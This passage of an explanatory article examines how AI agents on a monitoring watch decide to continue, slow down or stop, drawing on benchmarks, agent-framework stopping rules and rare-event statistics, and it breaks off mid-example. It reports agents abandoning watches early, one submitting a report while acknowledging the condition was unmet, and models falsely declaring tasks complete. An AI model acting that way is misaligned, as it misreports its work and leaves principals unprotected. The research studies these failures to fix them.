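# When an AI agent on watch should keep checking, check less often, or stop

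## What a watch duty is and how it can end

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and does it with tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a command line. Most tasks people give agents end when the agent finishes the work. A watch is instead a standing duty to notice an event and act on it or report it. The agent usually can't make the event happen sooner, so it can only check for it. Each check uses money, computation or attention, and most checks are empty, meaning they find nothing. After a long run of empty checks, the agent has to judge whether to continue as before, check less often, check in some other way, or stop.

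Notebookcheck's *Free to use AI tool can burn through hundreds of Dollars per day* gives an example from February 2026 involving OpenClaw, a free program that turns a personal computer into an AI agent. One user reported on X that OpenClaw woke the agent every 30 minutes to check for pending tasks, and each time sent about 120,000 tokens of accumulated text (a token is a short word or a piece of one) to Claude Opus, an expensive model. Each check cost about $0.75. The agent was in effect checking whether it was daytime yet, which a clock could have shown for free, and about 25 checks overnight cost $18.75 in total.

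### What people ask agents to watch

People mostly ask agents to watch for ordinary things. A user can ask ChatGPT to say when a package arrives. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, it then checks the user's Gmail every hour and can stop once a defined end condition is met. Gemini Spark, Google's agent for background tasks, can react to an email from a particular sender or follow a topic in the news. Programmers have agents watch a build or a deployment. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 test tasks for monitoring agents, includes watching a share price until it reaches $500 and watching a jobs page for a role that mentions particular software, then applying for it.

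The principal is the person or organisation the agent keeps watch for. In these examples, the principal loses little if the agent is an hour late. But when the agent is watching for a silent failure or an attack, the delay itself causes damage.

### A running example: backups that stop working

In an invented example, a company copies its data to backup storage every night, and an agent tests whether those copies can still be restored. About once every 1,000 days, a fault such as an expired encryption key silently breaks the backups. The nightly copying still looks normal, and only a test restore reveals the fault. Each test costs $0.50. Each day the fault goes undetected costs the company an expected $2,000, for example from a 1-in-500 chance of needing the backups that day and losing $1 million without them. With no watch, the company would find the fault some other way after 30 days.

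The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Here it is 0.001 per day. The detection delay is the time between the event and its discovery. The backstop delay is how long the event would go unnoticed if nobody kept watch, which here is 30 days. An unwatched fault therefore costs 30 × $2,000 = $60,000. Since a fault happens about once every 1,000 days, going without a watch costs the company an average of about $60 a day.

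A test costs $0.50, far less than the $60 loss the agent is there to prevent. But an agent that ran one every minute would spend $720 a day, twelve times that loss. A sensible interval lies somewhere between never and every minute, and can be calculated with a short formula.

The example also shows that a long silence may mean little. The chance of 100 days in a row without a fault is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%, so an agent that tests daily should expect to find nothing in three months.

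### Four kinds of watch

A fault in the backups is a lasting one that can arise at any time. Suppose that the test restore never misses a fault, so that its detection probability (the chance that a check reveals the event if it has happened) is 1. Each successful restore then proves that the backups were sound at that moment, but not that they will be sound the next day. If the hazard rate is 1 in 1,000, tomorrow's risk is the same after 300 empty checks as after three, so the empty checks are no reason to stop. A very long run of them does suggest, however, that the agent's initial estimate of the hazard rate was too high.

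Things are otherwise when the target may or may not be there already. Say that an agent is combing a company's logs for an intruder who might have got in last week. Among 1,000 comparable companies, 200 had an intruder, so the base rate (how often the event occurs among comparable cases, before any evidence from this one) is 20%. One pass through the logs reveals an intruder 70% of the time if there is one. The agent makes a pass and finds nothing. Of the 200 companies with an intruder, a pass would have exposed 140 and missed 60. The other 800 have nothing to find. An empty check thus leaves 860 companies, 60 of them with an intruder, and 60/860 is about 7%. That is the posterior probability, the probability once the evidence so far has been taken into account. In general, with a probability p before the check and a detection probability d, the probability after an empty check is

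p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

A second empty check lowers the 7% to about 2%, but only if it could catch what the first one missed. Reading the same incomplete log again adds no information. When each check can catch what earlier ones missed, repeated empty checks in this kind of watch are a reason to stop or look elsewhere.

Investigators found Air France Flight 447, which disappeared over the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people on board, by looking elsewhere. After two years of unsuccessful search, the French accident investigators asked for a new analysis of where the wreckage probably lay, based on the failed searches and everything else known about the crash. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes the method, which applies the same updating to a whole map. An empty search lowers the probability that the wreck is in the area searched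 and raises the probability that it is somewhere else. In the third year the searchers used the new map and found the wreck after one week of undersea search. They knew there was a wreck to find, whereas an agent looking for an intruder can't be sure there is one.

The third kind is an awaited event with a rough due date, such as a parcel, a colleague's reply or the end of a long computation. Checking well before the due date is nearly worthless, since the agent already knows what it will find. Suppose that of 1,000 parcels 20 get lost and 980 arrive, all but 10 of them within nine days. After nine days, 30 parcels are still outstanding, and 20 of those are lost. A parcel that hasn't arrived by day ten has therefore probably gone astray, whereas on day two its absence only meant that it hadn't arrived yet. At that point it is more useful for the agent to tell the principal that the parcel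 is probably lost than to keep quietly checking for it.

The last case is the brief event, such as a ten-minute dip in a share price, which is gone if the watcher misses it. An hourly check has a one-in-six chance of catching that dip. A check that finds nothing does not show that the event has yet to happen, because it may have come and gone since the previous check. Maldaner and colleagues built most of their tasks around conditions that persist, such as an email that stays in the inbox, and left brief ones for later work. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* warns users that its monitors are a poor fit for time-critical jobs like buying tickets the moment they go on sale. Brief events also leave little time for a second check, which makes a false alarm (an alarm when the event has not happened) more likely.

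Real watches mix these kinds. An intruder may already be in the system or may arrive next month, so an agent that has searched the old logs thoroughly can reasonably stop looking for a past intrusion while continuing to watch for a new one.

### Giving up early and checking obsessively

*Tell me when*, an October 2025 blog post from Microsoft Research, describes two opposite ways agents fail at waiting. Some give up after a few attempts. Others check obsessively until they fill their context window, the most text a model can take in at once. The same agents can read email and look up prices perfectly well, so the problem is not a lack of skill.

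In one case from SentinelBench, an agent running on GPT-5.4 gave up its watch with the message that it had checked the chats and "did not find any conversation where Diana Miller @mentioned you." That would be a fine answer if the user had asked whether Diana Miller had mentioned them yet, but ending the watch was a failure because she still could. In the backup example, the same mistake would be to test for two weeks, find nothing wrong and declare the backups sound. Stopping the tests would save at most a few dollars a day and bring back an expected loss of about $60 a day.

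To judge which error an agent is making, we need to know the value of information from its checks, which is how much better the expected outcome is when the agent can look before deciding. The number of empty checks alone is not enough, since four empty passes through the logs may be plenty and 400 empty test restores may be too few. The OpenClaw agent's checks had almost no value of this kind, because it would have done nothing at three in the morning whatever it found.

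### What an agent can do besides stopping

The simplest change is to check less often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already does this when the user names no interval. After each check, the model picks a delay between one minute and one hour, longer when nothing is pending. OpenClaw users can confine checks to certain hours of the day, which would have dealt with the $18.75 spent overnight. Checking less often means that the agent detects events later. If the agent polls, meaning that it checks at times of its own choosing, and the event is equally likely at any moment, the average delay is half the interval between checks.

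Making each check cheaper saves money without changing how often the agent checks. Most of the $0.75 in the OpenClaw case paid for rereading old conversation. According to OpenClaw's documentation, running each check in a fresh session cuts it from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. At the same price per token, a 5,000-token check would have cost about three cents. Another way to save money is to run a crude test before the expensive one. One tool in SentinelBench compares the text of a web page with an earlier copy every second, and calls the language model only when something new has appeared. The danger is that a cheaper check may be less likely to detect a problem. A script that confirms that last night's backup file exists is far cheaper than a test restore, but it would miss the fault the company is worried about.

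Often the agent doesn't need to poll, because it can set up an event trigger, which wakes it when something changes. ChatGPT offers these triggers for some activity in Gmail, Slack and GitHub. In April, Anthropic (2026) added a Monitor tool to Claude Code that runs a background script and passes its output to the agent as it appears. Avoiding polling can save a lot of tokens. In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) simulated an agent waiting for a remote job to finish. When the job took 24 hours and the agent checked every 15 minutes, keeping its whole history, it used 152,025 tokens on average. With a plain script that called the agent once, at the end, the average was 212.

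The gap arises because a polling agent rereads the record of all its earlier checks each time it checks. If a check uses c tokens and every earlier check adds h more, then n checks use about nc + hn(n + 1)/2 tokens, which grows with the square of n once n is large. In the simulation, doubling the wait from 12 to 24 hours multiplied the tokens by 3.7. An agent that saw only the current status at each check avoided this quadratic growth and used 11,881 tokens over 24 hours, still more than fifty times as many as with the script. The job was trivial and the model small, so the exact ratios will not carry over to other settings, but token use should still grow in the same way.

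A trigger needs a signal, though, and some events don't produce one. For example, a backup that can no longer be restored sends no message. A trigger can also fail unnoticed, for instance when the connection to the mailbox lapses, so the agent still needs to check the trigger occasionally.

The agent can also ask the principal. The principal may know that the parcel left late, may no longer care, or may be able to say how much harm a day's delay would do, which the agent can otherwise only guess. Asking takes up a person's time, and the answer may be slow. Hunt and colleagues point out that an agent that shuts down while it waits, and wakes when the reply arrives, uses no more resources for a three-day wait than for a three-second one. The watch itself should continue in the meantime.

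An agent can also hand the watch over to a script, another agent or a person better placed to keep it. The successor needs to know what the watch is for, what the checks have covered so far and what to do when the event happens. Hunt and colleagues remark that an agent has saved nothing if its note reads "waiting for the thing".

### How a watch ends

A watch can end as planned, either when the event happens and the agent reports it or when a deadline passes after which the event would no longer matter. The principal may also call off the watch. Or the agent may conclude that further checks are not worth the effort, which is the hardest ending to get right.

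The software can also end or pause a watch. Recurring tasks inside a Claude Code session expire after seven days, to limit how long a forgotten one can run. That limit is reasonable for watching a build but would be close to useless for the backups, where the chance of a fault in any given week is about 0.7%. Anthropic directs users who need something longer-lasting to other kinds of scheduling. ChatGPT may pause inactive tasks, and it pauses a task that needs the user's approval until the user approves.

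A watch can also lapse. Gemini Spark does not run a scheduled task if the user has reached a usage limit when the task comes due. In a Claude Code background session, a loop that sets its own pace stops if its next check comes due while the process is down, and the notice appears only when the process restarts. To the principal, a lapsed watch can look like a quiet one, since neither raises an alarm. Hunt and colleagues call this a silent stall, and their remedy is for the system to post the reason where people will see it, as in "blocked: out of quota since 03:14". Without such a notice, the backup company again faces its 30-day delay, or possibly a longer one, because staff who believe an agent is testing the backups have less reason to test them themselves.

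## How current AI agents behave when told to watch

A watch can lapse because of a usage limit or a stalled process, but in tests, agents also often end it themselves before the event has happened. Most of the evidence comes from simulated websites, because researchers can't replay a real event, such as a software project gaining its 10,000th star on GitHub, for each agent they test.

In October 2025, Microsoft Research published early results from 28 simulated scenarios. Its agent did well on tasks lasting a minute or less, but succeeded only 5.6% of the time on tasks lasting an hour or two. The researchers then put the agent inside SentinelStep, a fixed routine that repeats a set of actions at intervals until a stated condition holds. SentinelStep estimates a suitable interval from the task and adjusts it during the watch. It also saves the agent's state after the first check and starts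 every later check from there, so the record of old checks does not pile up. Success rose to 33.3% at one hour and 38.9% at two. These percentages match 1, 6 and 7 successes in 18 runs, so the sample was probably small. Because SentinelStep changed several things at once, it is also hard to tell whether the saved state, the intervals or the fixed ending condition helped most.

### One hundred simulated watches

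In June 2026, Maldaner and colleagues released SentinelBench, a larger version of the same test. Its 100 tasks run in ten imitations of familiar web applications, including an email client, a team chat and a stock-trading site. Each run lasts up to ten minutes by default. A script delivers emails and changes share prices, and the event the agent is waiting for happens after a random delay of ten seconds to ten minutes. The agent reports the event by opening a contact form, which ends the run.

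In 38 tasks the agent only has to look, for example to see when a repository reaches 2,000 stars. Another 42 require it to do something, such as open each chat to see whether anyone has sent a file, or apply for a job. In the remaining 20 the condition never comes true, and the agent passes only if it never opens the form. Without those 20, an agent could open the form after nine and a half minutes every time and pass most of the look-only tasks without watching anything.

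Each agent had one of two ways to wait, sleep or wait_for. Sleep pauses the agent for a number of seconds that the agent chooses. Wait_for is the page-comparing tool mentioned earlier. The agent gives it a condition and a time limit, and when something new appears on the page, the tool has the language model check whether the change meets the condition. If it does, the agent resumes its work. Otherwise, the tool keeps comparing. On a busy page, the minimum gap between these checks grows from 10 seconds to 60. The tool also reloads the page after three minutes, and then at longer gaps, in case the page doesn't update by itself. When the time limit runs out, it reloads the page once more and has the model check everything that has changed since the start.

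The table shows results for GPT-5.4 set to low reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and Qwen 3.5 9B, a small model the researchers ran on their own hardware. Reaction times cover only the tasks the agent solved.

| Model and tool | Condition never met (of 20) | Look only (of 38) | Action needed (of 42) | Total solved | Median cost | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, wait_for | 19 | 35 | 21 | 75 | $0.23 | 51.7 s |
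| GPT-5.4, sleep | 14 | 29 | 25 | 68 | $1.17 | 42.3 s |
| GPT-4o, wait_for | 19 | 24 | 5 | 48 | $0.13 | 22.8 s |
| GPT-4o, sleep | 20 | 20 | 6 | 46 | $0.29 | 48.6 s |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, wait_for | 19 | 19 | 10 | 48 | $0.01 | 60.1 s |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, sleep | 19 | 15 | 15 | 49 | $0.02 | 123.8 s |

A high score in the first column doesn't prove that an agent is patient, because an agent that never reports anything can't raise a false alarm. GPT-4o with sleep got all 20 tasks in that column right but solved only 6 of the 42 that called for action.

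With wait_for, GPT-5.4 completed 11 more tasks in the first two columns and four fewer in the third. A likely reason for the drop is that the tool can read only the open page, while in many of the action tasks the decisive fact is one click away, such as a file inside an unopened chat. The researchers did not test this explanation.

GPT-5.4 cost about five times as much to run with sleep as with wait_for. In the logs, agents with sleep paused for only five to ten seconds at a time or didn't pause at all. GPT-5.4 made a median of 19.5 tool calls with sleep and 6 with wait_for. It reacted about nine seconds sooner with sleep, but the faster reaction cost a median of 94 cents. Even at the backup company's $2,000 a day, nine seconds of delay cost only about 20 cents. The two weaker models cost more and reacted more slowly with sleep.

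Fixed pauses also waste time in waits of only a few seconds. In *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, Su, Shao and colleagues (2026) had a small model watch the screen continuously and wake the main agent when a page had finished loading, which cut wasted time by 53%.

### Stretching the wait to 40 minutes

Maldaner and colleagues then slowed the scripts to a quarter of their speed, so that a task could last 40 minutes, and ran GPT-5.4 again. With wait_for, it solved 69 tasks at a median cost of $0.48. With sleep, it solved 56 at a median cost of $4.65, and the most expensive run cost $31.15. Making the wait four times as long made the runs with sleep about four times as expensive. That is less than the quadratic growth Hunt and colleagues found in their simulation, perhaps partly because many of the agents using sleep stopped before the end.

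In most of the failures with sleep, the agent gave up before the event. Agents with wait_for gave up early less often, but were slightly more likely to miss the event and keep watching until time ran out. These two failures need different fixes, because better detection would not help an agent that has already stopped watching.

Some agents ended early even though they had read the page correctly. The agent that found no message from Diana Miller was right. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues explain in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, that it opened the contact form to report that there was no message, in effect acknowledging that the condition was unmet and submitting anyway. GPT-5.4 with sleep opened the form in 6 of the 20 ten-minute tasks whose condition never came true.

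The wording of the benchmark's instructions may have contributed to this. The agent is supposed to open the form once the conditions hold "and/or sufficient actions are taken", and an agent that has gone through every chat might count that as sufficient. But every agent received the same wording, and GPT-5.4 with wait_for failed only one of those 20 tasks, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

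### Why a progress report can end the watch

Part of the cause may be how agent software decides that a task is over. An agent runs in a loop in which the software sends the model the task and the results so far, the model requests a tool, and the software runs it. In many systems the loop ends when the model replies with text and requests no tool. This works well for most tasks, since a model that has finished writes its answer and needs no more tools. But during a watch, the model may write "nothing yet, I'll keep looking" without requesting a tool, and the software then treats that message as the final answer and ends the watch.

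*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) examines how 17 widely used agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) decide whether to continue. In 13 of them, the decision depends on something the model generates. Six of those 13, including OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, stop when the model's reply contains no tool request. Three stop when the model calls a special tool to signal that it has finished, two look for a keyword in its text, and two don't document the signal they use. Of the other four frameworks, three leave the decision to the software's own rules, such as a limit on the number of rounds, and one documents too little to classify. The researchers chose the frameworks to cover a range of popular tools, so 13 out of 17 is not an estimate for all agent software.

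They also read the source code of five systems used in finished products, and all five check whether the model has requested a tool. Pipecat, a toolkit for voice agents, doesn't call the model again after a tool returns an empty result, so an empty check could end the loop before the model had written anything. OpenHands, a programming agent, marks a run as finished when the model replies with text alone, although it has a separate status for stuck agents. It would therefore record a watch that ended with "nothing yet" as a completed task.

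There is direct evidence that text-only replies halt work on tasks other than watching. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues with this stopping rule, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted, and the simulated user had nothing to add. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research agent that wrote down a hypothesis and announced that it was ready for its next instruction. This ended the run after about 65 seconds, before the agent had done any experiments.

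In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took away the tool a model needed for the next step and assigned that step to another system. This is closer to waiting, since a watching agent can't make the next thing happen either. Models wrongly reported the whole task as completed in 64.4% of cases, up from 6.2%. The experiment made both changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

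The claim that stopping rules cause agents to end a watch early is still an inference, because none of these studies compared the same watch with and without a way to report progress and carry on. In SentinelBench, an agent can fail the 20 tasks whose condition never comes true only by opening the form, which takes a tool call, so those failures did not come from a text-only reply. They do fit a broader version of the explanation, in which the agent has no way to tell the user "nothing yet" without ending the watch.

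If an agent can quit at each turn, more turns make it more likely to quit wrongly. For example, if an agent has an independent 2% chance of wrongly ending its watch at each turn, the chance that it is still watching is 89% after 6 turns (0.98^6) and 67% after 20. GPT-5.4's median number of tool calls was roughly 6 with wait_for and 20 with sleep. Having fewer chances to quit may be one reason why wait_for helped, because during the wait the model can only answer yes or no about the condition, and a "no" keeps the watch going.

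Even a tiny chance of quitting adds up over a long watch. If the agent testing the company's backups has a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending the watch after each daily test, it has about a 31% chance of stopping within a year. The daily chance of a fault is also 1 in 1,000, so in about half of all cases the watch would end before the fault occurred. A ten-minute test would almost never reveal this flaw.

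### Remembering to look

In SentinelBench, the agent has nothing else to do, and the task specifies what to watch. An assistant with other work has to remember that it is supposed to be watching something and decide for itself when to check. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls the question of when such an agent should act unprompted "barely studied".

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests AI agents with a version of Virtual Week, a board game from psychology. The game measures prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something at the right moment later on. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and picks one of three ways to carry on with the day. It also decides whether any errand is due, using a menu that mixes real errands with distractors.

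The cue for some errands appears in the scene itself. For example, breakfast is the cue to take an antibiotic. Other errands depend on the time, which the agent learns only by checking a clock. For 15 errands, the cue is in another source, such as email, a calendar or an appointment portal, which the agent sees only if it asks for it. Liu and Gabriel confirmed that a player who looked in all the right places could do every errand on time.

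The study tested eight models, from the small Qwen3 8B to GPT-5.4, in eight set-ups. Single agents without extra help did best when the cue was in the scene. They completed 46.4% of the errands that required the clock. Adding up the results for each of the other sources, they completed 4 of 120 errands, or about 3%. In one run, GPT-5.4 missed an errand because it never looked at the updates on a library hold, and nothing in the scene pointed to them. The models seldom looked at all, making 106 queries across the eight runs, or about 13 per simulated week.

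Liu and Gabriel also tried an automatic reminder every 30 simulated minutes, which prompted the agent to consider checking but revealed no hidden cues. Success rose to 60.4% on errands that required checking the clock and to 15.8% on those that required checking another source, a total of 42 more successes across the eight models. But the agents also chose 489 actions that were not due, up from 199. The average overall score, which penalises both missed errands and wrong actions, fell from 60.0% to 57.8%.

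The reminder affected models differently. GPT-5.4's score rose slightly, from 72.5% to 74.1%, while Qwen3 14B's fell from 43.1% to 30.3%. Letting each model decide whether to have reminders and how often produced the best average score, 65.1%. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with this option.

Checking more often was not enough either. In one set-up, three helper agents suggested what to check and a coordinator decided what to do. The eight runs made 1,661 queries, more than 15 times as many as the single agents, yet the coordinators completed only 6 of the 120 errands whose cue was hidden in a source other than the clock. Liu and Gabriel then replayed the same runs with a majority vote of the helpers in place of the coordinator's decision. The vote got 20 of the 120 right, so the coordinators had probably passed over useful evidence, although the vote also took 655 wrong actions and some of the 20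 may have been lucky guesses. An agent that fails to act on an event may therefore have checked and then decided badly, which more frequent checking will not fix.

### Short waits, frequent events and older models

All these watches are short. SentinelBench's last up to 40 minutes, and PM-Bench simulates a week in 80 turns with no real waiting between them, so neither can show how an agent behaves after a month of empty checks. However, *Always-On Agents* cites a test in which models became much worse at remembering what they were meant to do later as their context grew.

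The events are also far more common than in many real watches. The event arrives within the run in four out of five SentinelBench tasks, and PM-Bench has about one errand for every step. In the backup example, the chance of a fault in any ten minutes is about 1 in 144,000. An agent that reports too readily loses some points in SentinelBench, but if it were watching for something so rare, nearly all its reports would be false alarms. Maldaner and colleagues acknowledge that their event times are artificial, which also means an agent can't benefit from learning how often a page usually changes.

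GPT-5.4 was the strongest model in SentinelBench, but OpenAI has since released several successors. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from Wang and colleagues, who asked models in a simulated telecom help desk to label each message with the stage the task had reached. While work was under way, GPT-5.5 was right only 11.5% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra was right every time once the researchers had removed some formatting that their software rejected. After the work was done, GPT-6 Astra was right only 48.1% of the time, and its wrong labels all named an earlier stage. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern, at 94.7% during the work and 63.6% afterwards.

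If this carries over to watching, newer agents should give up early less often, but they may be slow to accept that the event has happened. However, a help desk is very different from a quiet watch, and labelling a message is easier than waiting. GPT-5.4's early endings are therefore better evidence that the fault can occur than of how common it is today.

Longer tests are becoming practical. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose simulated clock runs normally while an agent works and jumps ahead when nothing is happening, so that a month-long scenario takes hours. Web browsers make this harder because they use the clock for tasks such as checking security certificates, and every program in the test has to agree on the time. Hunt and colleagues have designed WaitBench, a benchmark that also uses a simulated clock. It keeps the model the same and varies the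 software around it, with some events arriving late, early or twice. This could help show whether a watch ends because of the model or because of the loop it runs in.

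## Estimating how likely an event is when it has not yet happened

In SentinelBench, a script decides when the event will happen, but in a real watch the agent has to estimate the hazard rate itself, often before the event has ever happened. Dividing the number of events by the number of days would then give a rate of zero, and if that were the true rate, no check would be worth making. The agent therefore needs something besides its own empty checks to make a usable estimate.

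### Starting from comparable cases

Suppose the backup company has gone 100 days without a fault, so the figure of one fault per 1,000 days can't come from its own record. Its backup provider has recorded 10 faults in 10,000 customer-days across all its customers, or 1 in 1,000 (a customer-day is one customer observed for one day). But the customers that replace their encryption keys every three months, as this company does, had 4 faults in 1,000 customer-days, or 1 in 250. Using the second rate would raise the expected loss without a watch from $60 a day to $240. Both records are accurate, and the company belongs to both groups.

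Philosophers call this the reference class problem, because the probability of an event can change with the group, or class, of cases one compares it to. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it arise for other interpretations of probability, including degree of belief, and not only for the frequency interpretation, as some people think. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. The provider could test which grouping best predicts faults across thousands of customers, but the company can't do this with its one set of backups.

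A narrower group resembles the company more closely but contains fewer events, and the 4 faults could easily by chance have been 2 or 6. A reasonable compromise is to start with the broad group's rate and adjust it using the company's own record. The agent can also check what it would do under each estimate. Here, a 50-cent test is worth running at either rate, so the choice of group affects only how often to run it.

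### What a clean record can rule out

Sometimes there are no comparable cases. A clean record still puts a ceiling on the rate, which the rule of three gives in one step. Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented the rule to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

If an event has probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record. The ceiling is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

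(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. The 5% is a convention, and *SignalCount* (2026), which describes a system for estimating how many records match a description, uses 10% instead, which gives a ceiling of 2.3/n.

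*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A contrast agent, which radiologists use to make scans clearer, is known to cause a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives a ceiling of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent. Even if the new agent were as dangerous as the old one, there would be a 78% chance of no serious reactions in 167 patients.

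For the backups, 100 quiet days give an upper limit of 3% a day, thirty times the rate the company assumed. The agent would need 2,995 quiet days, or just over eight years, to rule out a daily rate above 1 in 1,000 from quiet days alone.

Even if the upper limit on an event's rate is low, the event can still happen many times given enough opportunities. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour nobody observed during a model's development is likely to become prominent once people use the model at scale. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without an event are consistent with a rate as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300 events in a million uses.

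The rule also requires each trial to be a fresh chance for the event to happen, so checking more often within the same period does not lower the ceiling. If an agent tests the backups every minute for a day and finds no faults, its 1,440 checks give a ceiling of 3/1,440 faults per minute. That equals three faults per day, the same ceiling that one day without a fault would justify.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up several ceilings exaggerates the risk. If ten backup systems all run for the same 100 days without a fault, each has a ceiling of 3% a day, and the ceilings add up to 30%. But the group as a whole also had no faults in those 100 days, so the ceiling for a fault in at least one of them is 3% a day.

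### An average instead of a ceiling

To calculate an expected loss, the agent needs an average over the event rates that are still possible. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, gives one. After s events in n trials, the estimated probability of an event in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no events, this is 1/(n + 2), or about 1% after 100 days.

Laplace's rule assumes that, before the first trial, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. To find the chance that the event happens the day after n quiet days, we can draw p at random from that range, draw another such number for each day, and count the event as happening on any day whose number is below p. The first n days are all quiet only when p is the smallest of n + 1 random numbers, which has a chance of 1/(n + 1). For the event to then happen on the next day, that day's number must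 be the smallest of n + 2 and p the second smallest, which has a chance of 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)). Dividing the second chance by the first gives 1/(n + 2).

After 100 days without the event, the rule of three gives 3% and Laplace's rule gives 1%, mainly because the first is an upper limit and the second is an average. Under Laplace's assumption, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 3/(n + 1), which is almost exactly the limit from the rule of three. The rule of three doesn't itself assume anything about which rates were likely beforehand, so it can't be used to work out how probable any particular rate is. Its 95% means that the method sets the limit too low in at most about 5% of cases.

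Laplace's assumption is strange for rare events, since it gives even odds that the backups fail on more than half of all days. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes his formula as common in safety work and its starting estimate of 1/2 as generally conservative. But a high estimate of one probability can lead to a low estimate of another. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject after Smith's newborn daughter became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, following about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 in 250,000 babies, so her chance of having it depended heavily on the test's false-positive rate, and no one had yet seen a false positive. Her chance was about 2% if that rate was at the rule-of-three ceiling of 3/13,000, and 100% if it was zero. After consulting medical experts, the researchers arrived at a rate of 1/14,000,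 which put her chance at about 5%.

They recommend starting from what is already known. For the new contrast agent, they took the old agent's risk of 0.15% as the average and assumed a 95% chance that the true risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate was 0.022%, whereas Laplace's rule gives 0.59%. Their estimate fell so far because they had given the starting estimate only as much weight as data on 28 patients. If they had given it the weight of 5,000 patients, the result would have been 0.145%, close to the old risk. An AI agent therefore has to choose both a starting estimate and how much evidence that estimate should count for.

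### Updating the rate as quiet days pass

The gamma-Poisson update makes that weight explicit. It assumes that events arrive at a constant rate of λ per day, regardless of what has happened before, so the chance of t quiet days is e^(−λt). The agent doesn't know λ, and represents its uncertainty by a gamma distribution, a curve whose height at each λ is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ). Its mean is a/b, and it carries the weight of a record of a events in b days. Multiplying it by the chance of the silence gives λ^(a−1)e^(−(b+t)λ), which is the same kind of curve with b + t in place of b. After t quiet days, the mean rate is therefore

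a / (b + t).

If k events happen in that time, the mean is (a + k)/(b + t).

The provider's 10 faults in 10,000 days happened at other companies, so the agent might give ten of those days the same weight as one of its own. It then starts with a = 1 and b = 1,000. The table compares this weighting with a lighter and a heavier one, all starting at a rate of 1 fault in 1,000 days.

| Weight of the first estimate | After 100 quiet days | After 1,000 quiet days |
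|---|---|---|
| 0.1 faults in 100 days | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 fault in 1,000 days | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10 faults in 10,000 days | 1 in 1,010 | 1 in 1,100 |

The estimate halves after b days without the event. With a = 1 and b = 1,000, it would take almost three years to fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Even then, the expected loss without a watch would be $30 a day, which matters when deciding whether to stop.

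Engineers use the same method on equipment that seldom fails. In a worked example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission starts with industry data for a reactor component, equivalent to 1.32 failures in 1,137 running hours. The plant's record is 146 hours with no failures. Combining the two lowers the estimated rate from 1.16 to 1.03 failures per 1,000 hours, whereas an estimate from the plant's record alone would be zero.

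### When silence is weak evidence

These formulas all assume that the checks would have detected the event if it had happened. If checks can miss events, finding nothing supports a weaker conclusion. For example, an hourly check has a one-in-six chance of catching a ten-minute dip in a share price, so 100 checks that find nothing give an upper bound of 18 dips per 100 hours, six times the 3 that the rule of three would give.

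Several checks can also miss the same event, as when ten agents all read the same incomplete log. Even if the log is complete, the agents may not report what it shows. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs of AI agents on long tasks. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the figures cover only failed runs, they don't show how often agents fail to act on such evidence overall.

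A broken sensor stays silent whether or not the event has happened. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes a case close to the running example. An engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from the main database, and when colleagues looked for the daily backups, they found the storage empty. The backup program was for version 9.2 of the database software, but the database ran version 9.6, so the program had been stopping with an error. The system sent emails about the errors, but the receiving mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. GitLab recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours earlier for other work. It still lost changes to roughly 5,000 projects, about 5,000 comments and about 700 new user accounts. According to GitLab's handbook,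 the company now tests every day whether it can restore its databases.

Even a small chance of a broken sensor can account for nearly all the remaining risk. Suppose that the backup company relied on alert emails instead of test restores, and that nothing else would reveal a fault. There is a 5% chance that the emails have never worked. If they do work, they report any fault at once. Now imagine 1,000 such companies over 1,000 days:

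- At 50 companies the emails don't work, so there is silence whether or not a fault occurs. About 32 of these companies have a fault by the end.
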